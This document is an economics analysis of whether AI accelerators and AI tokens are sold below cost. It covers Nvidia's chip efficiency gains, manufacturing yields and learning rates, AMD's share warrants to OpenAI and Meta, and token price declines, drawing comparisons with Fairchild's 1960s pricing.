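Rubin's effect on the cost of computing is less certain. Morgan Stanley puts the price of a rack at $7.8 million, almost twice that of the previous one, so a Rubin rack has to do about twice the work to be equally good value. *엔비디아 베라 루빈 '폭풍 출하'…한국산 HBM4도 '불티'* (박, 2026) reports Nvidia's own figure of ten times as many tokens from the same electricity. If the new rack drew no more power than the old one and buyers got only a third of that gain, the hardware cost per token would still fall by about 40%.

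### Where the cheaper computing came from

Bill Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, breaks down the gains in speed in *DL Efficiency Through Technology* (2024), his slides for a workshop on data-centre electricity. The slides show the speed of a single Nvidia processor at AI work rising about 5,000-fold between 2012 and 2024.

| Source of the gain | Times faster | Doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Lower-precision numbers | 32 | 5.0 |
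| More complex instructions | 12.5 | 3.6 |
| Smaller transistors | 3 | 1.6 |
| Skipping zeros | 2 | 1.0 |
| Two dies instead of one | 2 | 1.0 |
| Together | 4,800 | 12.2 |

Dally explained the list in a talk at the National University of Singapore, transcribed in *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series* (2026). Early chips did AI arithmetic with 32-bit numbers because Nvidia had designed them for graphics and scientific work. To multiply two numbers, a chip combines every bit of one with every bit of the other, so halving the length of both cuts the work to a quarter. Nvidia went from 32 bits to 16, then 8, then 4.

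Fetching and decoding an instruction uses about 30 picojoules of energy by Dally's figures, while a single multiplication and addition uses 1.5. Nvidia introduced an instruction that does 128 operations at once, using about 110 picojoules. This reduced the overhead from twenty times the energy of the useful work to about a fifth of it, and Dally puts it at 11% in current chips.

The last two rows are weaker. Skipping zeros only helps when half the numbers in a calculation are zero, and Dally admitted that Nvidia "kind of cheated" by counting two dies as one processor. A second die makes the product faster but costs as much as the first, so it does little to lower the cost of computing.

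Dally works for Nvidia, so he might be expected to give its designers more credit than TSMC's factories. He also measured the contribution of smaller transistors by performance per watt. They take up much less space as well, which gave the designers room for the extra arithmetic units, so his figure of 3 is probably somewhat low. But *Defying Moore*, an article in Communications of the ACM, also finds a modest gain. It compares chips of the same size, about 800 square millimetres, made on TSMC-style 12-nanometre and newer 3-nanometre processes. On large language models the newer chip is at best 2.9 times faster, whereas the traditional reading of Moore's Law would suggest 8 times.

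The reason is that an accelerator spends part of its time waiting for memory. Suppose 64% of the running time is arithmetic, 26% is waiting for data from memory, and 10% depends on delays within the chip. By the article's estimates, the newer process speeds up the arithmetic 14.5 times and doesn't speed up the memory at all. If it also cuts the internal delays by a factor of 2.6, the chip is

1 ÷ (0.26 + 0.64 ÷ 14.5 + 0.10 ÷ 2.6) ≈ 2.9

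times faster. A wafer on the newer process costs 2.62 times as much, so each dollar spent on the processor die buys only about 11% more computing. Smaller transistors still pay, because the die is a small part of what an accelerator costs. On a chip like the B200, with $900 of dies in a total of $6,400, the older process would have saved about $560 and made the chip up to 2.9 times slower.

Larger systems make bigger models possible, but the buyer pays for every processor. Dally said the computing needed to train a leading model had grown 10 million times, and that a factor of 2,000 in that growth came from running thousands of processors in parallel. Good links between processors do save money, since a processor waiting for others costs as much as a busy one. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity for agentic inference, meaning running models that carry out long tasks, grew 4.6 times in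 a year while raw computing grew 2.6 times. Faster memory and better links are likely reasons for the difference.

Nvidia's gross margin has risen from an average of about 62% in the five years before 2023 to about 75% now. For a chip that costs the same to make, that raises the price by about 50%, enough to cancel a year of technical progress at Epoch AI's rate of 49% a year. Lower precision reduces buyers' costs, but Epoch AI's rate leaves out most of that gain because it counts a 4-bit operation as half of an 8-bit one. Companies that can run their models at lower precision have therefore seen their costs fall faster than that rate.

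Nvidia's engineers could think of shorter numbers or bigger instructions without the company having made millions of chips. Dally estimated that designing a new processor takes 3,000 person-years. At $400,000 a person-year, an illustrative figure, the design costs $1.2 billion, which is $12,000 a chip if Nvidia sells 100,000 and $300 if it sells 4 million. Higher volume therefore spreads the design cost over more chips, which can happen without any improvement in manufacturing.

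The H100 gives a rough test of whether production experience alone lowers prices, because Nvidia sold essentially the same chip for three years. Epoch AI's figures imply that Nvidia had sold about 0.9 million H100s and H200s (the same processor with more memory) by the end of 2023 and 4.3 million by the end of 2025, a little over two doublings. If each doubling had cut the cost by 20%, the rate measured for memory chips, and the price had followed, it would have dropped from $30,000 to about $18,000. Epoch AI puts the 2025 price at $26,000. Across all accelerators, the computing a dollar bought grew by only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, when the H100 dominated sales, and roughly doubled in a year once Blackwell replaced it. Buyers got cheaper computing from new designs and very little from continued production of an old one. The H100 may well have become cheaper to make, but if so, Nvidia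 or its suppliers kept the saving.

### What better yields could save

Making more accelerators should lower their cost mainly by raising yield. Yields of current accelerators are trade secrets, so Epoch AI assumes plausible ranges for the B200 of 40–70% for the processor dies and 65–95% for the packaging step that joins them to the memory. These ranges reflect uncertainty about a single product, but they also give an idea of how much a product's yield could improve during its life.

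| | Lowest yields | Middle | Highest yields | Nothing ever fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Die yield | 40% | 60% | 70% | 100% |
| Packaging yield | 65% | 80% | 95% | 100% |
| Two good dies | $1,350 | $900 | $770 | $540 |
| Dies and memory per working chip | $6,540 | $4,750 | $3,860 | $3,440 |
| Packaging and other parts | $1,600 | $1,600 | $1,600 | $1,600 |
| Total | $8,140 | $6,350 | $5,460 | $5,040 |

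Going from the lowest yields to the highest cuts the cost by a third, but the $2,700 saved is only about 8% of a $35,000 price. When Fairchild raised its yield from about 2% to 50%, the cost of a die fell by 96%. A factory that already gets 60% can't cut its costs that much by raising its yield.

Yield gains also don't compound across generations, because each new chip starts with low yields again. Even if the GB300 had the full improvement and the P100 had none, better yields would explain a factor of 1.5 in the 37-fold gain between them, or about a tenth of it when counted in doublings.

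Die yields look poor partly because the dies are so big. If flaws are scattered at random, a process that yields 60% on 800-square-millimetre dies would yield about 88% on dies a quarter of that size. Older survey data on ordinary chips fit this. *Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector* (Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues, 2026) reports that from 2005 to 2008, buyers recorded yields above 75% on 89% of their orders from Taiwan and on every order from China. China probably did better because its factories mostly made older generations of chip, while Taiwan's made the newest. The paper also cites a contract in which TSMC guaranteed one customer a yield of at least 65% on the first 300 wafers, which suggests where yields on a new product might start.

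Evidence on HBM yields is even thinner, although memory is now the largest cost. A stack fails if any layer fails. If each layer had a 97% chance of surviving (an invented figure), 69% of twelve-layer stacks would work, compared with 78% of eight-layer ones. Nvidia is reportedly moving its 2027 chip, Rubin Ultra, from twelve layers to eight. *Nvidia reportedly shifts Rubin Ultra toward 8-high HBM as memory costs rise* (Wang, 2026) attributes the change to the price of memory, which makes speed a better buy than capacity.

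Memory is the clearest case of prices rising along with output. HBM production has grown fast, so its makers must have learned a good deal, but buyers are paying more per gigabyte. Epoch AI estimates that processor dies made up 13% of spending on accelerator components at the end of 2025 and memory 63%. If doubling output made the dies 20% cheaper, the component cost of an accelerator would fall by 2.6%, and a rise of about 4% in the price of memory would cancel that saving.

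### Learning in other companies' factories

Fairchild made its own chips, so what its workers learned lowered its own costs. Nvidia has no chip factories. It relies on TSMC and, according to Epoch AI, on SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron for memory. The best recent evidence on how much such suppliers learn comes from a paper by Goldberg and four other economists, first released in July 2024 and revised in February 2026.

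The economists used a quarterly survey from 2004 to 2019 in which chip designers without factories reported how many wafers they had bought, at what price, and from which country. It has 17,089 responses and covers about a fifth of the wafers such companies bought worldwide. It leaves out memory chips. Because it doesn't identify suppliers, the economists treat each country as one manufacturer, which for Taiwan is close to treating it as TSMC.

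As in the earlier study of memory chips, they had to infer costs from prices. They first estimated how readily buyers switch between suppliers, which determines how much a supplier can charge above its cost. They then assumed that suppliers set output to maximise profit over time, and worked backwards to the cost. Finally they checked how that cost moved with experience, allowing for wages, the complexity of the wafer and general trends. A supplier's experience with one technology is

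its own past output of it + 0.18 × its past output of other technologies + 0.14 × everyone else's past output of it.

The economists estimated the two weights from the data and got a learning rate of 22.3%, with a 95% confidence interval of 16.4% to 27.9%. The estimate hardly changes under other assumptions about how suppliers compete.

The estimated learning rate depends on the spillovers. It drops to 4.5% if suppliers learn only from their own output of the same technology, and is 12.4% if they also learn from their other technologies. Most of the difference comes from latecomers. Chinese factories entered the market for 90-nanometre chips at much lower prices than Taiwan and Japan had, and their prices then fell slowly. Leaving out spillovers makes these factories look as if they learned very little, while including them suggests that they learned much of what they needed from others before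 they started. If the rest of the world has made 10 million wafers, a newcomer that has made none begins with the equivalent of 1.4 million wafers of experience.

Early subsidies could also explain the low entry prices, and the paper can't rule this out, though latecomers in several other countries show the same pattern. The paper also acknowledges that part of what it measures is general progress, such as better printing equipment that every factory can buy. The data stop in 2019, before the processes that make today's accelerators, so the 22% is only a guide to what TSMC is learning now.

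### Who keeps the saving

How much a customer saves as the manufacturer learns depends largely on what the customer pays for. In the contracts that Goldberg and colleagues describe, the customer buys wafers, and the manufacturer replaces those that fall below an agreed minimum yield. Above that minimum, the customer benefits from any improvement in yield. If the yield on a $17,000 wafer with 63 dies rises from 50% to 70%, Nvidia's cost per good die falls from $540 to $385, with no change in TSMC's price. But if TSMC learns to process the same wafer with less labour or machine time, TSMC's cost falls, and Nvidia gains only if TSMC lowers the price.

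Rivals gain as well, because AMD, Apple and Google also use TSMC, and an engineer who fixes a fault in the printing step fixes it for all of them. Nvidia took about 7% of advanced wafers in 2025. If a price cut had led it to order 10% more, total output would have risen by 0.7%. Even if no advanced wafers had been made before 2025, the 22% learning rate means this increase would have lowered costs by about 0.25%, for Nvidia and its competitors.

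In the earlier worked example, the best price rose above cost when each early unit lowered later cost by half as much. A designer whose supplier keeps half the saving is in the same position, and it has even less reason to cut its price if its rivals also get the saving.

TSMC does have a reason to lower prices to move down the learning curve, and it appears to do so. Goldberg and colleagues calculated that Taiwan's wafer prices would have been about 9% higher if its manufacturers had ignored how current output lowers future costs. Those manufacturers gave up 8.6 percentage points of margin, far more than manufacturers in any other country. So learning-curve pricing does exist in the accelerator supply chain, one step before Nvidia, though the discounted price still leaves a profit. The figures are medians up to 2019, when fewer customers were competing for the same capacity.

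Some learning does stay with the designer. Nvidia's engineers find out which parts of a layout fail most often and how to work around them, and they use that knowledge to design the next chip.

### A new chip every year

How long a product stays on sale matters as much as how fast its cost falls. Suppose a company makes the same number of chips each month, the cost falls 20% with each doubling of cumulative output, and the chips made in the first month cost $100 each. (These figures are invented.)

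| Time on sale | Lowest constant price that covers all costs |
|---|---|
| 6 months | $72 |
| 1 year | $60 |
| 2 years | $50 |

If the company can sell the chip for two years before replacing it, it can set its opening price at half of its first month's cost and still break even. With six months, it can hardly go below three-quarters of that cost. If it charges $50 and has to replace the chip after a year, it never gets its money back.

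Nvidia's products have been getting closer to the top of this table. The H100 was the company's main seller for about two years. According to Epoch AI, the GB200 brought in the most money of any accelerator only in the first half of 2025, before the GB300 overtook it. The GB200 and GB300 are similar, so much of what Nvidia's suppliers had learned probably carried over. But Rubin needed a new generation of HBM, and Nvidia plans to keep replacing its chips every year.

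Very high output partly makes up for each chip's short production life. 박 reports that Nvidia now ships more than 1,000 Rubin racks a month, or at least 72,000 accelerators, the fastest start of any of its products. At that scale, suppliers get through the early doublings of cumulative output in weeks, but later doublings take longer. At a steady rate, the second year of production adds only one doubling, so makers lose little further learning by replacing a chip after a year. They do lose a year of selling the chip at the lower production cost they had reached.

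Some experience carries over when the process changes, though in the wafer study output of other technologies counted only about a fifth as much as output of the same technology. TSMC also keeps each process in use for years after Nvidia has moved on. If a company sold accelerators below cost to gain experience, most of that experience would stay with its supplier, and the company would be planning to replace the product within a year or two.

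## Where AI companies do sell below cost

AMD, Nvidia's closest rival among companies that sell accelerators, gives its largest customers shares, which lowers what they effectively pay for chips without changing the invoice price.

### AMD's penny shares

In October 2025 AMD gave OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, a warrant, which is a right to buy shares at a fixed price. OpenAI can buy up to 160 million AMD shares for a cent each, according to AMD's *Form 8-K* (2025). It earns the shares in instalments as it buys AMD's accelerators. AI companies measure large chip orders by the electricity the chips will draw, and OpenAI earns the first instalment once AMD has delivered one gigawatt. It earns the last only if it has bought six gigawatts and AMD's share price has reached $600. In the contract, the companies describe the warrant as a "material inducement" to buy. OpenAI firmly committed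 only to the first gigawatt. Meta received a very similar warrant in February 2026.

The warrant works like a rebate whose size depends on AMD's share price. When AMD (2026) announced the Meta deal, it told investors to expect revenue in the double-digit billions of dollars per gigawatt. Suppose that revenue is $20 billion and the chips cost AMD $8.8 billion to make, which matches its company-wide gross margin of 56%. The table shows how much of the $20 billion is left if AMD hands over a sixth of the warrant's shares with each gigawatt.

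| AMD share price | All 160 million shares | Shares per gigawatt | Left from a $20 billion sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| $165 (just before the OpenAI deal) | $26 billion | $4 billion | $16 billion |
| $420 | $67 billion | $11 billion | $9 billion |
| $540 (early November 2026) | $86 billion | $14 billion | $6 billion |
| $600 | $96 billion | $16 billion | $4 billion |

AMD gets less for the chips than they cost to make when its share price is above about $420. If the price stays near its November level and OpenAI earns every share, AMD will lose money on each unit, possibly more than the table shows. *AMD:s AI-avtal kostar över en miljard dollar* (Colliander, 2026) cites a Reuters report that Meta may buy up to $60 billion of chips over five years. At $540 a share, Meta's warrant would be worth more than all those chips.

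But AMD's shares were at $165 when it agreed to OpenAI's terms. The whole warrant was then worth at most $26 billion, and less in practice, because OpenAI might never meet all the conditions. That is a discount of about a fifth on $120 billion of chips, which still leaves the price well above cost. The rebate has become very large only because AMD's shares have more than tripled, and AMD's other shareholders have gained far more from that rise than they stand to give away.

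The cash side of AMD's business shows no sign of a loss. According to 东方财富网's *AI算力爆发！AMD财报会* (2026), an account of AMD's latest earnings call, third-quarter revenue was $13.4 billion, with a 56% gross margin. AMD forecast about $17 billion at 55% for the fourth quarter, when sales of AI accelerators should overtake those of server processors. Gross profit would rise from $7.5 billion to $9.35 billion, a margin of about 51% on the extra $3.6 billion of revenue. That margin would be impossible if accelerators made up most of the extra revenue and AMD sold them below cost.

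Those margins exclude the warrants. AMD recorded its first charge for them in the same quarter, as deliveries under the deals began. The charge was $1.1 billion and non-cash. AMD revalues the warrants every quarter, mostly based on its share price, so the charge grows when the shares rise. Colliander calculates that OpenAI and Meta could together own about 16% of AMD.

Unlike a price cut, a warrant also leaves the price unchanged for everyone else and gives the customer a reason to want AMD to succeed. ABI Research, a technology research firm, thinks the warrants give the customers power but also align their interests with AMD's, since the shares pay off only if AMD takes business from Nvidia. That gives the customers some reason to help make AMD's software work. Fairchild got a similar benefit when engineers designed its cheap gate into their computers and learned to trust it.

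The discount may have been less necessary than it looked in 2025, when one of AMD's accelerators was selling worse than expected. Lisa Su, AMD's chief executive, told investors in November 2026 that an Anthropic engineer had used Claude to get Anthropic's newest model running on AMD chips in a weekend. Anthropic has no AMD warrant, although AMD has promised to invest in it. Demand for AMD's chips now exceeds supply, and Bob O'Donnell, an analyst whom Colliander quotes, thinks customers' wish for a serious alternative to Nvidia mattered more than the incentives. If he's right, AMD's shareholders are paying for orders that would mostly have come anyway.

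### Google's chips and China's

Google long kept its TPU accelerators in its own data centres and rented out time on them. By July 2026 it had begun selling the hardware (Ghoshal, 2026, *Google is selling TPUs so enterprises can run AI on premises*). It sells whole systems that include networking and software, according to Haranas (2026), *Google Cloud Sales Explode 103 Percent As CEO Touts TPU ‘Extraordinary Demand’*. In the third quarter, these sales contributed meaningfully to the growth of the cloud division, whose revenue doubled to $30.7 billion.

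Over the same year, the division's operating margin rose from 23.7% to 36.2% (黃, 2026, *雲端營收翻倍 Google仍燒91億現金*). Alphabet, Google's parent, still spent $9.1 billion more cash than it took in that quarter because it invested $51.4 billion, largely in equipment that it will use for years. That deficit isn't evidence that Google sells below cost. The division's margin doesn't prove that TPUs are profitable either. If Google had sold $3 billion of TPU systems at a 10% loss, the margin would have been only about a point lower than if it had broken even on them. But Google has little reason to sell at a loss, because it gets its chips without paying a margin like Nvidia's and can charge much less than Nvidia and still profit.

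Chinese accelerators come closer to the 1960s pattern. Huawei's newest Ascend chips reportedly had a yield of about 20% in early 2024 and close to 40% a year later, when the production line became profitable for the first time. So Huawei had been selling them at a loss until yields improved. But unlike Fairchild, Huawei didn't need a very low price to find buyers, because American export rules kept Nvidia's best chips out of China. It lost money because its factories were still learning to make a difficult chip with older equipment.

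Moore Threads, a Beijing chip designer, had a gross margin of about −70% in 2022, meaning its goods cost 1.7 times what customers paid. By 2024 the margin was about 71%. Sales in 2022 were tiny, and the company had since moved from graphics cards towards AI systems, so the change in products probably explains more of the improvement than production experience does. Moore Threads still lost about 1.5 billion yuan in 2024, mainly because of research spending, though it was no longer selling its chips below cost.

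The Chinese state can also make domestic chips cheaper to run without their makers taking a loss. In 2025 several provinces offered to cut electricity bills by up to half, at taxpayers' expense, for data centres that used Chinese chips. The discount may matter more than a lower chip price if the chip uses more power than Nvidia's for the same work.

### Suppliers that finance their buyers

Nvidia more often invests in its customers than gives them discounts. Suppose it charges $100 for chips that cost it $25, and the buyer is a cloud company that is short of money. A $20 price cut would reduce Nvidia's profit from $75 to $55. If Nvidia instead buys $20 of the customer's shares, the customer also needs only $80 from elsewhere, but Nvidia keeps its $75 profit and owns the shares. If the shares hold their value, the customer has had no discount. If they become worthless, Nvidia is left with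 $55, the same as after the price cut. An investment is therefore a discount only to the extent that the supplier overpays for the shares.

Buying shares in a customer can increase a supplier's sales, because a customer that can't borrow won't buy even at a lower price. But the shares are likely to fall when demand for computing falls, which is also when the supplier's own sales drop. A price cut, by contrast, costs the supplier a known amount on the day of the sale.

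*Meta, Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), a newsletter based on company filings, lists seven ways AI suppliers and customers adjust the invoice price. Nvidia paid $2.0 billion in cash for shares in CoreWeave, a cloud company that rents out its chips. Even if those shares became worthless, the loss would equal a 1.7% price cut on one quarter's revenue. Nvidia returned $28.1 billion to its own shareholders in that quarter, more than $2 billion a week.

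IREN, another cloud company, in effect paid more than the invoice price for its Nvidia chips. It gave Nvidia rights over 30 million IREN shares, worth $793.4 million at the time, and added that sum to the recorded cost of the chips. Fairchild, by contrast, was selling chips below cost in 1964.

Some of the arrangements are loans or guarantees. By the end of March 2026, AMD had guaranteed up to $4.1 billion of its partners' data-centre rents, on leases of up to 15 years. If there were a 10% chance that the partners would default and leave AMD with half the bill (both figures are invented), the guarantees would cost AMD about $200 million on average, equivalent to a small discount on the chips in those buildings. Broadcom, which helps Google and others design chips, goes further and lends a customer the rent.

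Other deals resemble AMD's warrants. Cerebras, which makes very large AI chips, gave OpenAI warrants in return for a $20 billion commitment. CoreWeave gave OpenAI $350 million of shares in 2025 alongside a contract worth up to $11.9 billion. The shares amounted to a discount of about 3% on the full contract.

Critics call these deals circular because the same companies are one another's customers, suppliers and investors. Cape Fear Advisors replies that most finance is circular, and that the useful question is where the price adjustment appears in the accounts. It can appear in a supplier's revenue, a customer's equipment costs or other income, so outsiders have trouble adding it up. Some deals include no price adjustment. When Meta sold $37.5 billion of new shares in October 2026, Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom expressed interest in buying up to $5.0 billion of them at the same price as other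 investors.

### Subscriptions, free use and tokens

Losses on individual customers are easier to find in AI services, especially those with a flat price. In 2023 Microsoft charged $10 a month for GitHub Copilot, its coding assistant. Rickard (2023), in *Anticipate the Cheap*, repeated a rumour that the average user cost Microsoft $20 a month. If so, Microsoft was selling Copilot below marginal cost.

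With a flat price, profit depends on the mix of users. Suppose a subscription costs $20 a month, a light user costs $4 to serve, and a heavy user costs $100. If 10 of every 100 users are heavy, the seller takes in $2,000 and spends $1,360. If 20 are heavy, it spends $2,320 and loses money. AI agents, which can work for hours on one request, turn light users into heavy ones. In June 2025, GitHub began to charge extra for requests to its more expensive models beyond a monthly allowance.

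Cheaper computing doesn't necessarily make a flat-price subscription profitable. Fortune (2026) reported in June that analysts at the consultancy Bain found the cost of tokens halved between December 2024 and December 2025, while the number consumed grew by 450%. If a subscriber's use grew that much and the cost of serving each token halved, serving that subscriber would cost 2.75 times as much as before. Fairchild, by contrast, charged for each gate, so a customer who wanted five times as many paid for five times as many.

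When a company gives an AI product away, it sells at a price of zero and has to cover the cost another way. Meta earns its return on AI products through advertising, as Google does on the AI mode in its search engine. Google says AI mode earns less than ordinary search and partly blames it for the slowest growth in search advertising since 2023. An AI answer probably also costs more to produce than a page of links. Google may still make money on AI mode, but it is accepting a lower profit per search to keep people from asking a competitor.

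Companies that buy tokens directly pay for each one, and prices have fallen quickly. On 30 July 2026 OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80%, to $0.20 per million tokens that a customer sends and $1.20 per million that the model writes, according to the investor Tomasz Tunguz. Fairchild's cut from $25 to $5 was also 80%. If the new price still covers the cost of serving Luna, then either that cost was already at most a fifth of the old price or it fell at the same time.

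In September, Fortune (2026) published figures from Ramp, a company that handles business spending. Since the start of August, the average price Ramp's customers paid for a million tokens had fallen 38% at OpenAI, to 48 cents, and 22% at Anthropic, to 90 cents. Ara Kharazian, Ramp's economist, thought Anthropic probably had some power over its price but was losing it as OpenAI won a growing share of tokens. These averages also fall when customers switch to smaller models, so they overstate the cuts in list prices.

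The FinOps Foundation, an association for people who manage technology spending, says that the leading model companies used investors' money to sell below cost in the early years, and that this phase is ending. The technology analyst Benedict Evans is more cautious. In *Ways to think about token pricing*, he puts the price somewhere between the seller's marginal cost and what the buyer gains, and points out that nobody knows either figure.

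"True cost" can include training, the one-time computing that creates a model, or only the computing that answers each request. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on computing in 2024, of which only about $2 billion went to serving users. Its revenue was about $3.7 billion, which covered the computing for all its users, including the free ones, but OpenAI lost billions once research and training were counted. Measured by marginal cost, it was not selling below cost overall, though it surely was to some users.

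A company can recover training costs if it sells enough tokens before the model goes out of date. If a model costs $2 billion to train and earns 30 cents per million tokens after serving costs, the company breaks even after 6.7 quadrillion tokens. Google has reported processing about 1.3 quadrillion tokens a month across all its products, and at that rate breaking even would take about five months. If a better model replaces this one after three months, the company does not recover the full cost. A company that trains a new model every few months pays this start-up cost repeatedly, much as a chipmaker pays for new masks.

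Google's 2026 results don't show whether it sells tokens at a loss. Software developers were using almost 32 billion Gemini tokens a minute, or about 4 quadrillion a quarter. At OpenAI's average price of 48 cents per million, those tokens would bring in about $2 billion. If serving them cost Google twice that, it would lose $2 billion, and its cloud division would still have reported a profit of $11.1 billion if the rest of its business earned $13.1 billion. Fairchild's published accounts could have hidden a loss on cheap chips in the same way. An antitrust authority applying the tests for predatory pricing would need figures that no AI company publishes.

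### Why tokens get cheaper

Bain's figures look like a learning curve. If cumulative token sales grew about as fast as yearly use, which rose 5.5-fold, they doubled about two and a half times while the price halved. The price then fell 25% per doubling, close to the 28% that people used to quote for chips. But as with chips, the causation can run the other way, since cheaper tokens attract more use.

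Over a longer period, prices fell much too steeply for practice alone to explain. *Who Makes Money When Inference Gets 10x Cheaper?*, an essay from the venture capital firm Wing VC, gives the price of output at the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, as $60 per million tokens in November 2021 and $0.06 by late 2024. At a 20% learning rate, a thousandfold fall takes about 31 doublings of cumulative output, so the industry's total token count would have had to grow about two billion times.

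Better chips explain only a small part of the fall in price. At the recent growth rate of 49% a year for buyers of accelerators, the computing a dollar buys would have grown 3.3 times in three years, which leaves a factor of about 300 to explain. Much of this came from smaller models that match older, larger ones, and from designs that use only part of a model for each token. Engineers also found ways to use shorter numbers and to answer many requests at once. The newsletter Tech Economics lists competition as a cause alongside chips and software, so some of the fall is shrinking profit.

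A server that handles many requests together does less work for each, so a busy service costs less per token than a quiet one. But this saving depends on how many requests arrive at the same time, not on how many the company has handled in total, and a quiet service can compensate by renting fewer machines. Engineers who run a large service probably also find savings that others miss, but nobody has measured how large these are.

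The Chinese company DeepSeek entered the market with prices about 90% below those of established companies that had served far more tokens. If costs depended mainly on a company's own output, a newcomer could not have done that without heavy losses, but it could have if most of the savings came from published research and clever engineering. DeepSeek may also have accepted thin margins or losses, as other Chinese companies seem to have done in the price war that followed.

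In the two-period example with a cost of 80 that falls anyway, the firm did best to charge a high price and wait. By that reasoning, an AI company gains little by selling tokens at a loss to gain experience. It may still do so to win lasting customers or to collect records of how people use the model, which can help train the next one. Whether the customers would stay is doubtful, because a program that calls one company's model can often switch to another's with modest changes.

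### Who compares AI with Fairchild

Rickard, a software engineer, is one of the few named writers to have compared AI prices directly with Fairchild's. In October 2023 he told the story of the $1.05 television transistor, though he made RCA Fairchild's customer, while Sanders described it as the rival. Rickard put the early cost of making one transistor at $100 and quoted Sanders saying "We were selling into the future." He concluded that Copilot's losses made sense because better chips and software would lower the cost of running models.

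He was right that the cost per token would fall, and it has fallen enormously. He also avoided the usual difficulty with applying the Fairchild story to AI hardware, because he compared Fairchild with a company selling a service at a loss, not with Nvidia. But he expected most of the savings to come from other people's improvements. Microsoft would have received those savings whether it sold Copilot at $10 or $30, so they were a poor reason to sell at a loss, even though they were a reason to expect the losses to shrink. He also didn't allow for subscribers using far more tokens as tokens got cheaper.

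Wing VC compares AI more loosely to transistors, electricity and internet bandwidth, which all became cheap very fast. Total spending on them never shrank, and different companies kept the money each time. In AI, Wing expects the profits to go to companies with the most capable models or the most customers, and to owners of land and power. Tech Economics is more pessimistic about the sellers. It compares their position to a treadmill, because what they sold for a dollar last year now sells for about ten cents. Fairchild's prices fell almost as fast for a time, and its margins later shrank. Neither essay relies on the learning curve. Commentators on rising AI use more often cite the Jevons paradox, the 19th-century observation that more efficient steam engines led Britain to burn more coal.
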